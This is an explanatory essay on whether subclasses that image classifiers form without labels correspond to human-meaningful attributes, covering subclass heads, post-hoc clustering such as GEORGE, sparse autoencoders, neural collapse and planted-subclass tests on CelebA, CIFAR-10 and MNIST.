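# Whether subclasses found without labels match human-meaningful attributes in image classifiers, and how to check

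## Classes, subclasses and attributes

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed set of categories. People supply the categories and many labelled examples, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers mostly agree with the labels. The categories can be broad. In *Subclass Distillation*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2020) trained a network only to tell male faces from female ones, but allowed it to divide each sex into ten unlabelled groups. None of the labels were about hair, but one of the ten groups of women looks mostly blond.

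Müller and colleagues take groups like this one as a sign that the division has semantic meaning. They also use the groups to train a small network from a large one, because the small network learns more if it copies the finer groups along with the class predictions. Whether the groups match properties that people recognise is a separate question.

### From pixels to probabilities

A computer stores a colour photograph as a list of numbers, three for each pixel. Calvin University's *Image Embeddings*, a classroom exercise, works through a classifier for five kinds of flower. Each picture is 256 by 256 pixels, or 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 numbers. Most of the network (the "body") turns these into a vector, an ordered list, of 1,280 numbers. The final layer (the "head") turns the vector into five scores, one per flower. It has 1,280 weights for each flower, and it computes that flower's score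 by multiplying each number in the vector by the matching weight, then adding up the products and a constant.

Scores can be negative or larger than one, so a function named softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all. Suppose a face classifier gives a photograph a score of 2 for "female" and 0 for "male". The probability of "female" is then

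$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{0}} \approx 0.88,$$

and "male" gets the remaining 0.12.

The vectors that a network computes just before its final layer make up its feature space. Each image is a point in that space, and images with similar content should lie near one another. The flower exercise uses only three images, so it proves very little, but it illustrates what "near" means. Similarity runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). The two sunflowers have a similarity of 0.228 to each other, and of 0.063 and −0.095 to the tulip.

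Feature space matters for subclasses because it can preserve distinctions that the final output loses. Torralba, Isola and Freeman, in *Neural Networks as Distribution Transformers*, describe a network's layers as successive rearrangements of the data. Ideally, a two-class network maps every example of one class to one corner of the output space and every example of the other class to the opposite corner. A perfect male/female classifier would therefore give a blond woman and a dark-haired woman the same output, even though the two can still be far apart one layer earlier.

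Müller and colleagues illustrate the loss with a close-up of a horse's head, using a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. The picture's nearest neighbours by class scores are all horses, but the close-up of another head ranks only fifth. Its nearest neighbours in feature space all resemble the original. This is a single picture, presumably chosen because it made the point well. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) gives a medical example that covers a whole class. The network learned to separate benign from malignant skin lesions, and some of the benign photographs included a brightly coloured patch. Benign images with and without a patch occupy separate regions of the feature space, although the labels didn't record patches.

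### Why a subclass has no name

A class is a category that the network learns to predict from labels, such as "female". A subclass is a group of images within one class that either the network forms without subclass labels or a clustering method forms by grouping nearby points in feature space. A split is the division of a class into subclasses. An attribute is a property that people can name and label in an image, such as blond hair or eyeglasses.

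An image can have several attributes, but it belongs to only one subclass if each image is assigned to its most probable subclass. A woman who is blond, smiling and wearing a hat has three attributes but is in one subclass. Sohoni and colleagues therefore treat each combination of attributes as a subclass, so that cats and dogs of each colour, size and breed are counted separately. They use "subclass" both for true but unrecorded groups and for the groups an algorithm estimates. Forty yes/no attributes allow 2⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion. Ten subclasses can cover every combination of at most three attributes, since three give eight combinations and four give sixteen. Most attributes will therefore go unrepresented or share a subclass with others.

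Nor do subclasses come with words attached. In the network that Müller and colleagues built, the final layer has ten outputs for each class, and the probability of the class is their sum:

$$P(\text{female}\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{10}P(\text{female},k\mid x),$$

where *x* is the image and *k* numbers the subclasses. The labels bear only on the left-hand side. A woman with a probability of 0.95 in subclass 3 and a woman with 0.95 in subclass 7 are equally good answers as far as the label "female" goes, and swapping the two numbers throughout would change nothing. Clustering gives the same kind of result, a list of images with a number beside each. The word "blond" comes in only when a person looks at subclass 3 and proposes it, or when someone checks the subclass against labels from elsewhere.

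### CelebA

Such a check needs a dataset labelled with much more than the classifier's own classes, such as CelebA. The official page, *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, from MMLAB, a laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, lists 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. Each photograph is labelled with 40 yes/no attributes and the positions of five points on the face. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) introduced the dataset in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* and had a professional company produce its more than eight million attribute labels. The attributes include hair colour ("Blond Hair", "Gray Hair"), things people wear ("Eyeglasses", "Wearing Hat") and matters of taste such as "Attractive".

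"Male" is one of CelebA's 40 attributes, so a researcher can train a network on that label alone and then use the other 39 to see what the subclasses contain. Wu, Bezold and colleagues found in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), though, that the labels for "Male" and "Blond Hair" are far more consistent than those for "Pointy Nose". The photographs are also mostly of celebrities, taken by professionals, so a pattern of hair, make-up and lighting in CelebA may not exist in ordinary snapshots.

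### Three claims in one word

Someone who calls a network's subclasses "meaningful" may be making any of three claims.

1. Association: images in the subclass have the attribute more often, or less often, than images in the class as a whole.
2. Naming: people who look at the subclass can recognise what its images share and put it into words.
3. Reliance: the network's output depends on the attribute, so that changing the attribute and nothing else in the picture changes the output.

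Counting is enough to show that a subclass is associated with an attribute. Using CelebA's labels, one can compare the share of blond women in subclass 3 with the share among all women, and test whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. This takes little work and anyone can repeat it, but it can only find attributes that CelebA labels. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that many concept-based methods have a similar limitation, because they need predefined concepts with labelled examples. This is a handicap when the relevant cues are local, entangled or unknown in advance.

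Counting also doesn't show why the gap exists. Attributes in CelebA are correlated, and Liu and colleagues name "Attractive" and "Heavy Makeup" as a highly correlated pair. A subclass with a high share of blond hair could actually be based on heavy make-up, or on bright studio lighting, which CelebA doesn't label.

People have to name the subclasses found without labels. In an early, informal example, Liu and colleagues took single neurons from a network that had learned to tell individuals apart, averaged the faces that produced high, medium and low responses, and reported that a person could easily give each neuron a meaning, such as gender or race. But people are good at finding a meaning for almost anything. *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (Laina, Fong and Vedaldi, 2020) replaced the request for a name with a test that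 a person can fail. The participant sees some images from a group and then has to pick which of two new images belongs to it. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Accuracy on this task measures the group's coherence, or its describability if a short written description replaces the example images.

Their results are a good reason to distinguish naming from association, because people could often learn a machine-made group even when it agreed poorly with the categories in an existing labelled dataset. For example, a subclass of women in front of sponsors' backdrops might be obvious to anyone who looked but match none of CelebA's 40 attributes. A network's accuracy also can't replace the human test. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared how well people could interpret several vision models' features with the models' performance on three visual tasks, and performance did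 not predict interpretability on any of them.

Showing that a network relies on an attribute requires an intervention, which means changing something and observing the result. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain why using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of questions. The question on the lowest rung is whether A correlates with B, on the middle rung whether changing A changes B, and on the top rung whether changing A would have changed B in a particular case. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the rung above. Their worked examples concern language models, but the reasoning applies fairly directly to faces. A high share of blond hair in subclass 3 is evidence from the lowest rung, while "the network uses hair colour" is a claim on the middle rung.

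In the same paper, Joshi and colleagues warn that in topic modelling, a technique that groups words by how they occur together in documents, people have imposed meaning on arbitrary clusters by labelling them. Agreement on a name is therefore not evidence of what the network computes. Some definitions include the stricter standard. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, a feature for a concept must both predict the concept and be causally relevant to it.

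For a face classifier the obvious intervention is to edit a photograph so that blond hair turns dark while everything else stays put. There are then two outputs to watch, and they can come apart. The edit might move a woman from subclass 3 to subclass 7 and leave her total probability of "female" at 0.99. Hair colour would then matter to the split and hardly at all to the classification. Or dark hair might lower the probability of "female" a little for every woman, in every subclass, without any one subclass collecting the blondes. The classifier would rely on hair colour, and the subclasses would give no hint of it. I suspect

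 the classifier of using hair colour: an auditor who has seen only a blond subclass can write that much, and needs the edited photographs to write more. Even those support a conclusion only about the kinds of edit and the kinds of picture in the test.

### What an auditor needs to know

The distinction matters in practice because a classifier can do well on average but badly on one subclass. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. They measured its performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the network gives a random X-ray with the condition a higher score than a random one without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on pneumothorax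 cases with a chest drain and 0.77 on cases without one. A chest drain is the usual treatment, and 80 per cent of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had one. The overall figure therefore mostly reflected already-treated patients, while the network did worse on untreated cases, which can be fatal.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for such groups. An expert can list the important subgroups beforehand and label them, but this misses any subgroup left off the list. A person can read through the network's mistakes and look for a pattern, which is how a radiologist noticed the missing drains. Or an algorithm can cluster the images and flag clusters with many errors, after which a person still has to work out what the clusters are. Incomplete lists are still a concern in medical imaging. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain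 Analysis* (2026) notes that audits by recorded attributes miss differences that clinical records omit, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures do not always match the information developers have.

There is a decent argument for searching feature space. The network's prediction depends only on the feature vector, so two groups with the same distribution of vectors must get the same distribution of predictions. Sohoni and colleagues conclude that if one group within a class has a higher error rate than another, the two must be at least partly separable in feature space. However, *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes* points out that training pushes networks to discard nuisance variation, which is often what an auditor wants to find. Both can be true, because groups with different error rates must differ in feature space, but the difference may be too small for a clustering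 method to detect.

How well an auditor needs to understand a cluster depends on the task. Repairing a classifier may not require any understanding. Sohoni and colleagues retrain a network to do better on its worst cluster without anyone needing to know what the cluster contains. But telling a hospital which patients to double-check, or collecting more pictures like those in the cluster, requires a name that other people can apply.

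A claim that a classifier is biased or uses a shortcut requires evidence that it relies on the attribute. The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 probably arises partly because the network uses the drain as a sign of pneumothorax, but the two groups of patients may also differ in other ways that make one group's X-rays easier to read. Erasing the drains from the images and running the network again would be a more direct test. In a face classifier, an auditor who finds a blond subclass and rebalances the training data by hair colour may leave the real cue, perhaps make-up, in place. Failing to find a blond subclass also doesn't show that the classifier makes no use of hair colour.

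## How a network splits a class without subclass labels

Researchers can split a class without subclass labels in two main ways. They can build subclasses into the network's final layer and train them along with the classes, as Müller and colleagues did, or they can train an ordinary classifier and then cluster the images in its feature space, as Sohoni and colleagues did. Both methods involve choices that affect the result. If an auditor finds ten subclasses of similar size, for instance, their number and sizes may only reflect the method's settings.

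### The subclass head

An ordinary final layer has one output per class. A subclass head has *s* outputs for each of the *c* classes, or *c* × *s* in all, and a single softmax runs over the whole set. If $z_{j,k}$ is the score for subclass *k* of class *j*, the probability of that subclass is

$$P_{j,k}=\frac{e^{z_{j,k}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{c}\sum_{m=1}^{s}e^{z_{l,m}}},$$

and the class probability $P_j$ is again the sum over the class's subclasses. Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The loss here is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. For an image of class *y* it is

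$$L_{\text{class}}=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{s}P_{y,k},$$

and training uses the average over many images.

Suppose a network has two classes, "female" and "male", with two subclasses each. For a photograph of a woman, the female subclasses score 2 and 0, and the male subclasses score 0 and −1. Raising *e* to these powers gives 7.39, 1, 1 and 0.37, which add up to 9.76, so the subclass probabilities are 0.76, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.04. The total is 0.86 for "female" and 0.14 for "male", so the loss is −ln 0.86, or about 0.15. The loss is still about 0.15 if the two female scores are swapped, or if both are 1.43, which gives each female subclass a probability of 0.43.

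This loss doesn't prevent one subclass from taking every image in its class. Suppose the second subclass of each class gets a score of −20 for every photograph. Its probability is then practically zero, and the network becomes an ordinary classifier with one working output per class. It can classify just as well as before, so the loss doesn't penalize this collapse.

Training may even widen the gap between subclasses. Differentiating the loss shows that raising the score of female subclass *k* reduces the loss at a rate of $P_{\text{female},k}(1-P_{\text{female}})/P_{\text{female}}$, which is proportional to the subclass's current probability. In the example, the rates are 0.12 for the first subclass and 0.017 for the second. One training step therefore pushes the leading subclass's score up about seven times as hard, and if the change carries over to other photographs of women, the lead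 grows. Müller and colleagues found that subclasses could "die" during training with class labels alone.

### Spreading the images over the subclasses

Their remedy was a second term in the loss, which compares the images in a minibatch, the small set of images that the network processes in one training step. For each image *i*, let $v_i$ be the list of all *c* × *s* scores and $\hat v_i$ a normalised version of it. With *n* images in the minibatch, the auxiliary loss is

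$$L_{\text{aux}}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{e^{\hat v_i\cdot\hat v_i/T}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\hat v_i\cdot\hat v_j/T}}.$$

The dot product $\hat v_i\cdot\hat v_j$ multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds up the results, so it is large when two images have a similar pattern of scores. The numerator compares an image with itself, and the denominator is the average comparison with every image in the minibatch. The loss falls when different images have different patterns, because this lowers the denominator. Without normalisation, the network could reduce the loss just by making all its scores larger. Lowering the temperature *T* gives the most similar pairs more weight in the average. Müller and colleagues used a temperature of 2 for both CelebA and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.

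This example uses a minibatch of two images, each of a woman, with four outputs as before, vectors of length 1 and a temperature of 2. If both images have a high score for the same female subclass and equal, lower scores for the other three subclasses, their normalised vectors are identical and the auxiliary loss is 0. If their high scores are for different female subclasses, the dot product drops from 1 to −1/3 and the auxiliary loss drops to −0.28. The class loss is the same in both cases, so the total loss is lower when the two women are in different subclasses.

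With more images, the term also favours subclasses of equal size. If 100 images of women divide 90 to 10 between two subclasses, 8,200 of the 10,000 comparisons (counting each image with itself) are between images in the same subclass, compared with 5,000 if they divide 50 to 50. The complete loss is $L_{\text{class}}+\beta L_{\text{aux}}$, where the researcher chooses β to set the weight of the spreading term.

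Anyone who rebuilds the method has to decide how to normalise the vectors, because the paper's description and formula conflict. Müller and colleagues describe the normalised vectors as having a mean of zero and a variance of one, but the 1/*T* term in their simplified formula is correct only for vectors of length 1. A vector of ten scores with that mean and variance has a dot product of 10 with itself. At a temperature of 2, an image's comparison with itself would then be *e*⁵ (about 148) instead of *e*⁰·⁵ (about 1.65), and similar pairs would dominate much more strongly.

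To test the auxiliary loss, Müller and colleagues merged CIFAR-10's ten categories into two classes of five and gave the network five subclasses per class. They measured the result using entropy, which is 0 bits when one option has all the probability and log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, when ten options are equally likely.

| Average over three runs | Without auxiliary loss | With auxiliary loss | Maximum |
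|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of subclass use, over all images | 1.87 bits | 3.19 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Entropy of subclass probabilities, per image | 0.13 bits | 0.42 bits | 3.32 bits |

To measure subclass use, Müller and colleagues first assigned each image to its most probable subclass. Total collapse, with one subclass per class, would give 1 bit, so the network without the auxiliary loss had mostly but not completely collapsed. Its 1.87 bits correspond to between three and four equally used subclasses, and the 3.19 bits with the loss to about nine. Assignments of individual images remained fairly confident. A per-image entropy of 0.13 bits corresponds to a 98 to 2 split between two subclasses, and 0.42 bits to roughly a 92 to 8 split. On these figures, the auxiliary loss increased diversity but slightly reduced confidence, although Müller and colleagues present it as making predictions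 both confident and diverse.

Accuracy on the two merged classes was 94.2 per cent with or without the auxiliary loss, and 94.3 per cent with an ordinary final layer, which confirms that fitting the class labels didn't depend on how the images were split. Even use of the subclasses isn't evidence that they are meaningful, because assigning images to them at random would also score the full 3.32 bits. A better reason to expect meaningful subclasses is that the scores are weighted sums of the feature vector, so images close together in feature space get similar scores. The easiest way to separate images is therefore presumably along differences that the features already contain.

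### Clustering after training

Sohoni and colleagues call their method GEORGE. It starts from a network trained on class labels alone and forms subclasses in four steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and keep their feature vectors.
2. Reduce each vector to one or two numbers, for example with UMAP, an algorithm that draws a map on which close neighbours stay close.
3. Within each class, fit a Gaussian mixture, a model that treats the points as a set of bell-shaped clouds. Try every number of clouds from 2 to 10 and keep the one with the highest average silhouette score.
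4. Over-cluster: cut each cluster into five pieces, and keep a piece as a cluster of its own if this improves its silhouette score and it contains enough images.

The silhouette score compares two distances. If *a* is an image's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and *b* its average distance to the nearest other cluster, the score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

An image with *a* = 1 and *b* = 4 scores 0.75. A score near 0 means the image lies on the border between two clusters, and a negative score means it is closer to another cluster than to its own.

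The procedure over-clusters because standard methods often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, and these are frequently the rare groups on which a classifier does badly. Asking for more clusters from the start would catch them but also produce spurious ones, so step 4 keeps only the pieces that pass its two tests.

A high silhouette score shows that clusters are compact and far apart, but they may not match anything a person would recognise. For example, Sohoni and colleagues also tried clustering features from BiT, a network that other researchers had trained on a huge collection of images. On CelebA, these clusters matched the known groups much better than clusters from the classifier's own features did, but their silhouette scores were lower, so the automatic procedure would have rejected them. GEORGE's search for the number of clusters also starts at two, so it divides every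 class, even one with no real structure.

For CelebA and for Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which 95 per cent of the birds appear on the expected background of land or water, the standard version of GEORGE used the "loss component" instead of UMAP. This is a single number for how far an image's feature vector lies towards the wrong side of the boundary between the classes. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that using it comes close to picking out the images that the network got wrong or nearly wrong. They also left out over-clustering, because it split the range of values into strange intervals. On CelebA, the network had to tell blond from non-blond faces, and blond men were the group with the most errors. A cluster of hard images will contain many of them, but it may also contain blurred or wrongly labelled photographs.

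Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) explicitly split each class by difficulty in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*. After a first round of training, the images in each class that the network classifies correctly go to an "easy" branch and the rest go to a "hard" branch. The network then gets an output for each branch and trains again. More rounds can divide the branches further.

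They argue that the hard branch will contain mostly exceptions, because networks tend to learn simple cues such as the background first. Suppose 950 of 1,000 birds are on the expected background, 50 exceptions are on the other, and a network follows the background 98 per cent of the time. It misclassifies 19 of the 950 and 49 of the 50, so exceptions make up 72 per cent of the 68 errors but 5 per cent of all the birds. The argument depends on the network having a misleading cue to follow. If the classifier gets both smiling women and women in hats right, they will end up in the same branch.

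### Why there is anything left to cluster

If training continues after a network classifies every training image correctly, the feature vectors of each class move closer to a single point, an effect known as neural collapse. This reduces the differences within a class that clustering uses to find subclasses, and a complete collapse would remove those differences entirely.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested this by merging CIFAR-10's categories into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplanes with dogs. The feature vectors gathered into five tight groups, but each group consisted of two smaller ones that matched the original categories and were still there after 1,000 passes through the data. The separation didn't depend on one category having more errors than the other, so a difference in accuracy is sufficient for separation but not necessary.

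Arbitrary pairs are easy to separate. When Yang and colleagues used natural groupings from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, the network separated buses from bicycles, but not bicycles from motorcycles or crabs from lobsters. Women with different hair colours are surely more like the crabs and lobsters than like an arbitrary pair such as airplanes and dogs. Yang and colleagues also saw the fine structure in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG, and its strength varied with the training settings. If clustering finds no blond subclass, the reason may therefore be how the network was trained.

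### Recent variants

The two procedures are less separate than they look. Loo, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Projections of Teacher Embeddings for Few-Class Distillation*, compute subclass probabilities like those of Müller and colleagues from a network that is already finished. They object that the subclass head requires retraining a large network for every setting one wants to try. For each class they find the *S* directions in feature space along which its images vary most, after removing whatever the class scores already capture. They then divide the class probability according to an image's position along those directions:

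$$P_{j,k}=P_j\cdot\frac{\exp(u_k/\beta)}{\exp(u_1/\beta)+\dots+\exp(u_S/\beta)},\qquad u_k=d_k\cdot(h-m),$$

where *h* is the image's feature vector, *m* the average vector for class *j* and $d_k$ the direction for its subclass *k*. The setting β, which has nothing to do with the β above, controls how sharp the division is. This works for passing information to a smaller network, but it is less promising for interpretation. Loo and colleagues rotate the directions at random to even out the variation among them, so even if one direction had corresponded neatly to hair colour, the rotation would mix it with the others.

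*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) also leaves the feature space fixed. Its method places 15 prototypes, or reference points, in that space for each class and classifies an image by its distance to them. The prototypes are trained one after another, each on a different random sample, with a penalty on the dot products between prototypes of the same class. This penalty ignores how many images lie near each prototype, unlike Müller and colleagues' penalty on similarity between images, which evens out the subclasses. The number 15 was chosen because accuracy on the worst group stopped improving at about that point.

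Other variants change what goes into the clustering. In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) use features from CLIP, a general-purpose network trained on images and their captions. They cluster each class by affinity propagation, which selects some images as representatives and assigns every other image to one of them. The researcher doesn't fix the number of clusters but chooses a setting that makes them finer or coarser. They report a purity of 98.2 per cent on CelebA, again with blond and non-blond faces as the classes. This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because purity rises as clusters shrink. Also, only 6 per cent of CelebA's blond faces are male, so a single cluster of all the blond faces would already be 94 per cent female.

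*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar procedure that uses features from a vision-language model, a network that handles both pictures and text. The procedure first subtracts each class's average feature vector from the features of its images, to shift the focus from the main object to its surroundings. Subtracting the same vector from every image in a class leaves the distances within that class unchanged. The step therefore matters only when several classes are clustered together, since dogs in snow and cars in snow could then end up in the same cluster. A second model describes each cluster in five words.

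CLIP and similar networks may well give better clusters, as BiT did on CelebA, but those clusters don't come from the classifier being audited. Finding that a general-purpose network separates blond men from blond women doesn't show that the classifier does too.

In *Saliency Map-Guided Knowledge Discovery for Subclass Identification with LLM-Based Symbolic Approximations*, Bohne, Windler and Atzmueller (2025) cluster inputs together with their saliency maps, which mark the parts of each input that most affected the classifier's prediction. This worked better than clustering the inputs alone. They tested it on sensor recordings of things like insect wingbeats and hand gestures, so the gain may not carry over to faces.

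### Sparse autoencoders and overlapping groups

A subclass head or a clustering method normally puts each image in one group. A sparse autoencoder can put it in dozens. It is a small additional network that learns to rebuild a feature vector from a few entries in a long list of learned features. In the version that Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, study, the steps are

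$$a=\text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big),\qquad z=\text{TopK}_k(a),\qquad \hat x=W_d\,z+b_d.$$

Here *x* is the feature vector of an image. The weights $W_e$ and constants $b_d$ and $b_e$ turn it into a much longer list of numbers. ReLU replaces the negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. The weights $W_d$ then rebuild the vector from that list. Training reduces the squared difference between *x* and the rebuilt $\hat x$ and uses no class labels.

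Jacquier and colleagues used 8,192 units and kept 32, 64 or 128 of them active per image. The images that activate a given unit form a group. With 32 active units, an image belongs to up to 32 groups, and the average group contains at most 0.4 per cent of the images. An image of a blond, smiling woman in a hat could therefore be in a separate group for each of these attributes, whereas a split into ten subclasses would put it in only one.

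But these groups can span several classes, so they aren't subclasses. A unit for blond hair would collect men as well as women, and a researcher who wants groups within "female" would have to pick out the women afterwards. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Jacquier and colleagues measured what share of a unit's images came from its most common category. With CLIP features, the average was 22 per cent when they kept 32 units per image and 10 per cent when they kept 128. An extra penalty on units that were active but outside the top *k* raised the 22 per cent to 28. Low figures aren't necessarily bad, since a good unit for stripes would respond to both zebras and tigers. The more practical difficulty is that nobody can inspect 8,192 groups by eye, so someone has to choose which ones to look at.

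### What the method fixes in advance

| Method | When the groups form | Number of groups | Sizes | Groups per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subclass head (Müller and colleagues) | During training | Preset | Close to equal | One |
| GEORGE (Sohoni and colleagues) | After training | 2 to 10 per class, plus small extras | Unequal, above a minimum | One |
| Easy and hard branches (Garg and colleagues) | Between rounds of training | Up to double each round | Depend on error rates | One |
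| Prototypes (To and colleagues) | After training | 15 per class | Unequal | One, if nearest prototype |
| Sparse autoencoder (Jacquier and colleagues) | After training | 8,192 across all classes | Unequal | Up to 32, 64 or 128 |

Equal sizes limit how well a subclass can match an attribute. If ten subclasses each hold a tenth of the blond faces, and men are 6 per cent of those faces, a subclass containing every blond man is still only 60 per cent male. Common attributes have to be split across several subclasses. If 40 per cent of women had some attribute, no single subclass could hold more than a quarter of those women, and a perfect split would spread them over four subclasses. GEORGE's clusters can follow the sizes of the real groups more closely if the groups are already separate in feature space.

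With a subclass head, changing the number of subclasses or β requires training a new network, so two splits may differ because the networks differ. GEORGE clusters after training, so an auditor can keep one network and vary only the clustering. On CelebA, Sohoni and colleagues needed about 177 minutes to train the classifier and 17 to cluster its features. But because the clustering plays no part in training, it may pick up differences that the final layer doesn't use.

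## Tests with planted subclasses

There is no agreed list of the subclasses of "female", so a researcher who finds ten groups of women has no correct answer to compare them with. With planted subclasses, the correct answer is known. The researcher takes a dataset with known categories, merges several of them into one class, trains a network on only the merged labels, and then checks whether the subclasses found in the network match the original categories.

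### Two classes made from ten categories

Müller and colleagues made a two-class version of CIFAR-10 called CIFAR-2x5. One class contained airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer, and the other dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. The grouping has no theme, since both classes mix animals with vehicles. They scored their 20-layer network by counting how often the most probable subclass for a validation image was the one that corresponded to the image's original CIFAR-10 category.

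| Training | Ten-way accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network, all ten labels | 93.5% ± 0.2 |
| Two labels, subclass head and auxiliary loss | 64.6% ± 4.8 |
| Two labels, subclass head only | 39.3% ± 4.0 |
| Right class, subclass picked at random | 20% |

With the auxiliary loss, which spreads images over the subclasses, the network recovered far more of the categories than guessing would, but far fewer than a network that had the labels. The trained networks' figures are averages over three runs.

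The low score of 39.3 per cent seems to come mostly from dead subclasses and not from a bad division of the images. Without the auxiliary loss, the network used the equivalent of three or four subclasses. Each category makes up a tenth of the images and each subclass can stand for only one category, so four working subclasses can't score above 40 per cent, however well they divide the images.

In the best run, which reached 70.2 per cent, most of the errors were among birds, cats and deer. Assigning images among those three categories at random would lower the score by 20 points, and images placed in the wrong class lower it by about six more, which together would account for most of the missing 30. So the network may have barely told the three animals apart, which are also the categories in that class that look most alike.

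Müller and colleagues' result is seven points higher than the 57.6 per cent (± 5.0) for invariant information clustering, then the best method that used no labels. They conclude that a little supervision helps a lot. But this lead is weak evidence that class labels help a network find the categories within a class. Both results have spreads of about five points, and the class label already rules out half the categories, so guessing would score 20 per cent instead of 10.

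### Matching subclasses to categories

Subclasses have no names, so computing an accuracy requires first deciding which category each one stands for. Müller and colleagues matched subclasses to categories one to one, using the pairing that gave the highest accuracy. With five subclasses and five categories, there are 5! = 120 possible pairings per class. Choosing the best pairing on the same images used for scoring favours the method slightly, but with a thousand images per category it would raise the accuracy of a random split by only one or two percentage points.

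One-to-one accuracy measures agreement with one particular list of categories, so a network can lose points for finding a different division that people would also recognise. Suppose a class has 100 cats, 100 birds and 100 deer, and a network puts 50 indoor cats in one subclass, 50 outdoor cats in another, and all the birds and deer in the third. A person might find both cat subclasses sensible, but only one can be matched to cats, so the score is 50 + 0 + 100 out of 300, or 50 per cent. If each subclass is instead matched to its most common category, even when another subclass has the same one, the score is 200 out of 300, or 67 per cent.

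Müller and colleagues also convert accuracy into bits. A perfect subclass label would identify one of five equally common categories, which is worth log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If the subclass is right for a share *P* of images, and the errors fall evenly on the other four categories, the information left is

$$\log_2 5+P\log_2 P+(1-P)\log_2\frac{1-P}{4}.$$

The last two terms are negative and subtract the uncertainty that remains once the subclass is known. The best run was correct on 73.0 per cent of the training images, which gives 2.32 − 0.33 − 1.05 = 0.94 bits. The class label gives 1 bit, so the subclasses nearly doubled the information about each image. The average run was correct on 67.7 per cent, which gives 0.77 bits. Random guessing is correct 20 per cent of the time and gives zero bits.

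The estimate is on the low side because the network's errors were concentrated, and for a given accuracy, evenly spread errors leave the most uncertainty. For example, a subclass that contains only birds, cats and deer rules out airplanes and automobiles, even if it doesn't show which animal is in the picture.

The invented subclasses were also as useful as the real categories for training a smaller network. A small network trained to copy them reached 91.4 per cent on the two-class task, compared with 89.1 per cent for one trained on the two labels and 91.3 per cent for one trained on all ten. Yet the larger network it copied had sorted only 70.2 per cent of validation images into the right category. Subclasses can therefore help a second network without matching the categories people use, so such an improvement is poor evidence that they match attributes in CelebA.

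### Handwritten digits

MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, is an easier test. Müller and colleagues merged the digits 0 to 4 into one class and 5 to 9 into another, then trained a network with ten subclasses. It put 0.73 per cent of images in the wrong class. They illustrate the subclasses with example digits sorted into columns, but don't report how accurately the network separated the ten digits.

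A 2026 reimplementation, cybertronai's *MNIST-2x5 subclass distillation*, used a much simpler network with a single hidden layer, then trained a second network to copy the first one's subclasses. Over five seeds, the second network's one-to-one accuracy averaged 73.6 per cent (± 5.95) and ranged from 67.1 to 82.9. The write-up attributes a recovery rate above 95 per cent to the original paper, but that paper contains no such figure for MNIST.

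The best of the five results came from seed 0, which cybertronai had used to tune the weight on making each image's assignment confident. The other four average 71.3 per cent, a better guide to what a new run would give. The recovery rate was 82.9 per cent at a weight of 0.5 and fell to about 67 per cent at 0.3 and below. At 2.0, the network collapsed to one subclass per class and scored 21 per cent. An ordinary network of the same shape gets about 98 per cent of digits right when trained with the ten labels, so the images contain enough information to tell the digits apart. The method typically confused 1s with 2s and 7s with 9s.

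Both the network and the auxiliary loss differ, so this isn't a close replication. The loss here rewards even use of the subclasses over a minibatch and confident assignment of each image, and doesn't compare pairs of images. These differences make the broad agreement more interesting, because two rather different ways of spreading images over subclasses both recover a good part of the planted categories and give noticeably different results from one seed to the next.

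### Fine structure in collapsed classes

For clustering after training, neural collapse seems a more basic obstacle. The usual measure of it compares the spread within classes to the spread between them:

$$\text{NC}_1=\frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big).$$

Here *C* is the number of classes, Σ_W measures how feature vectors vary around their own class's average, and Σ_B measures how the class averages vary around the overall average. The dagger marks a generalised inverse, so the product acts like a division, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. With one feature, the measure is the variance within classes divided by *C* times the variance between them. It is zero when collapse is complete. In the second part of neural collapse, the class averages move to equal distances from one another.

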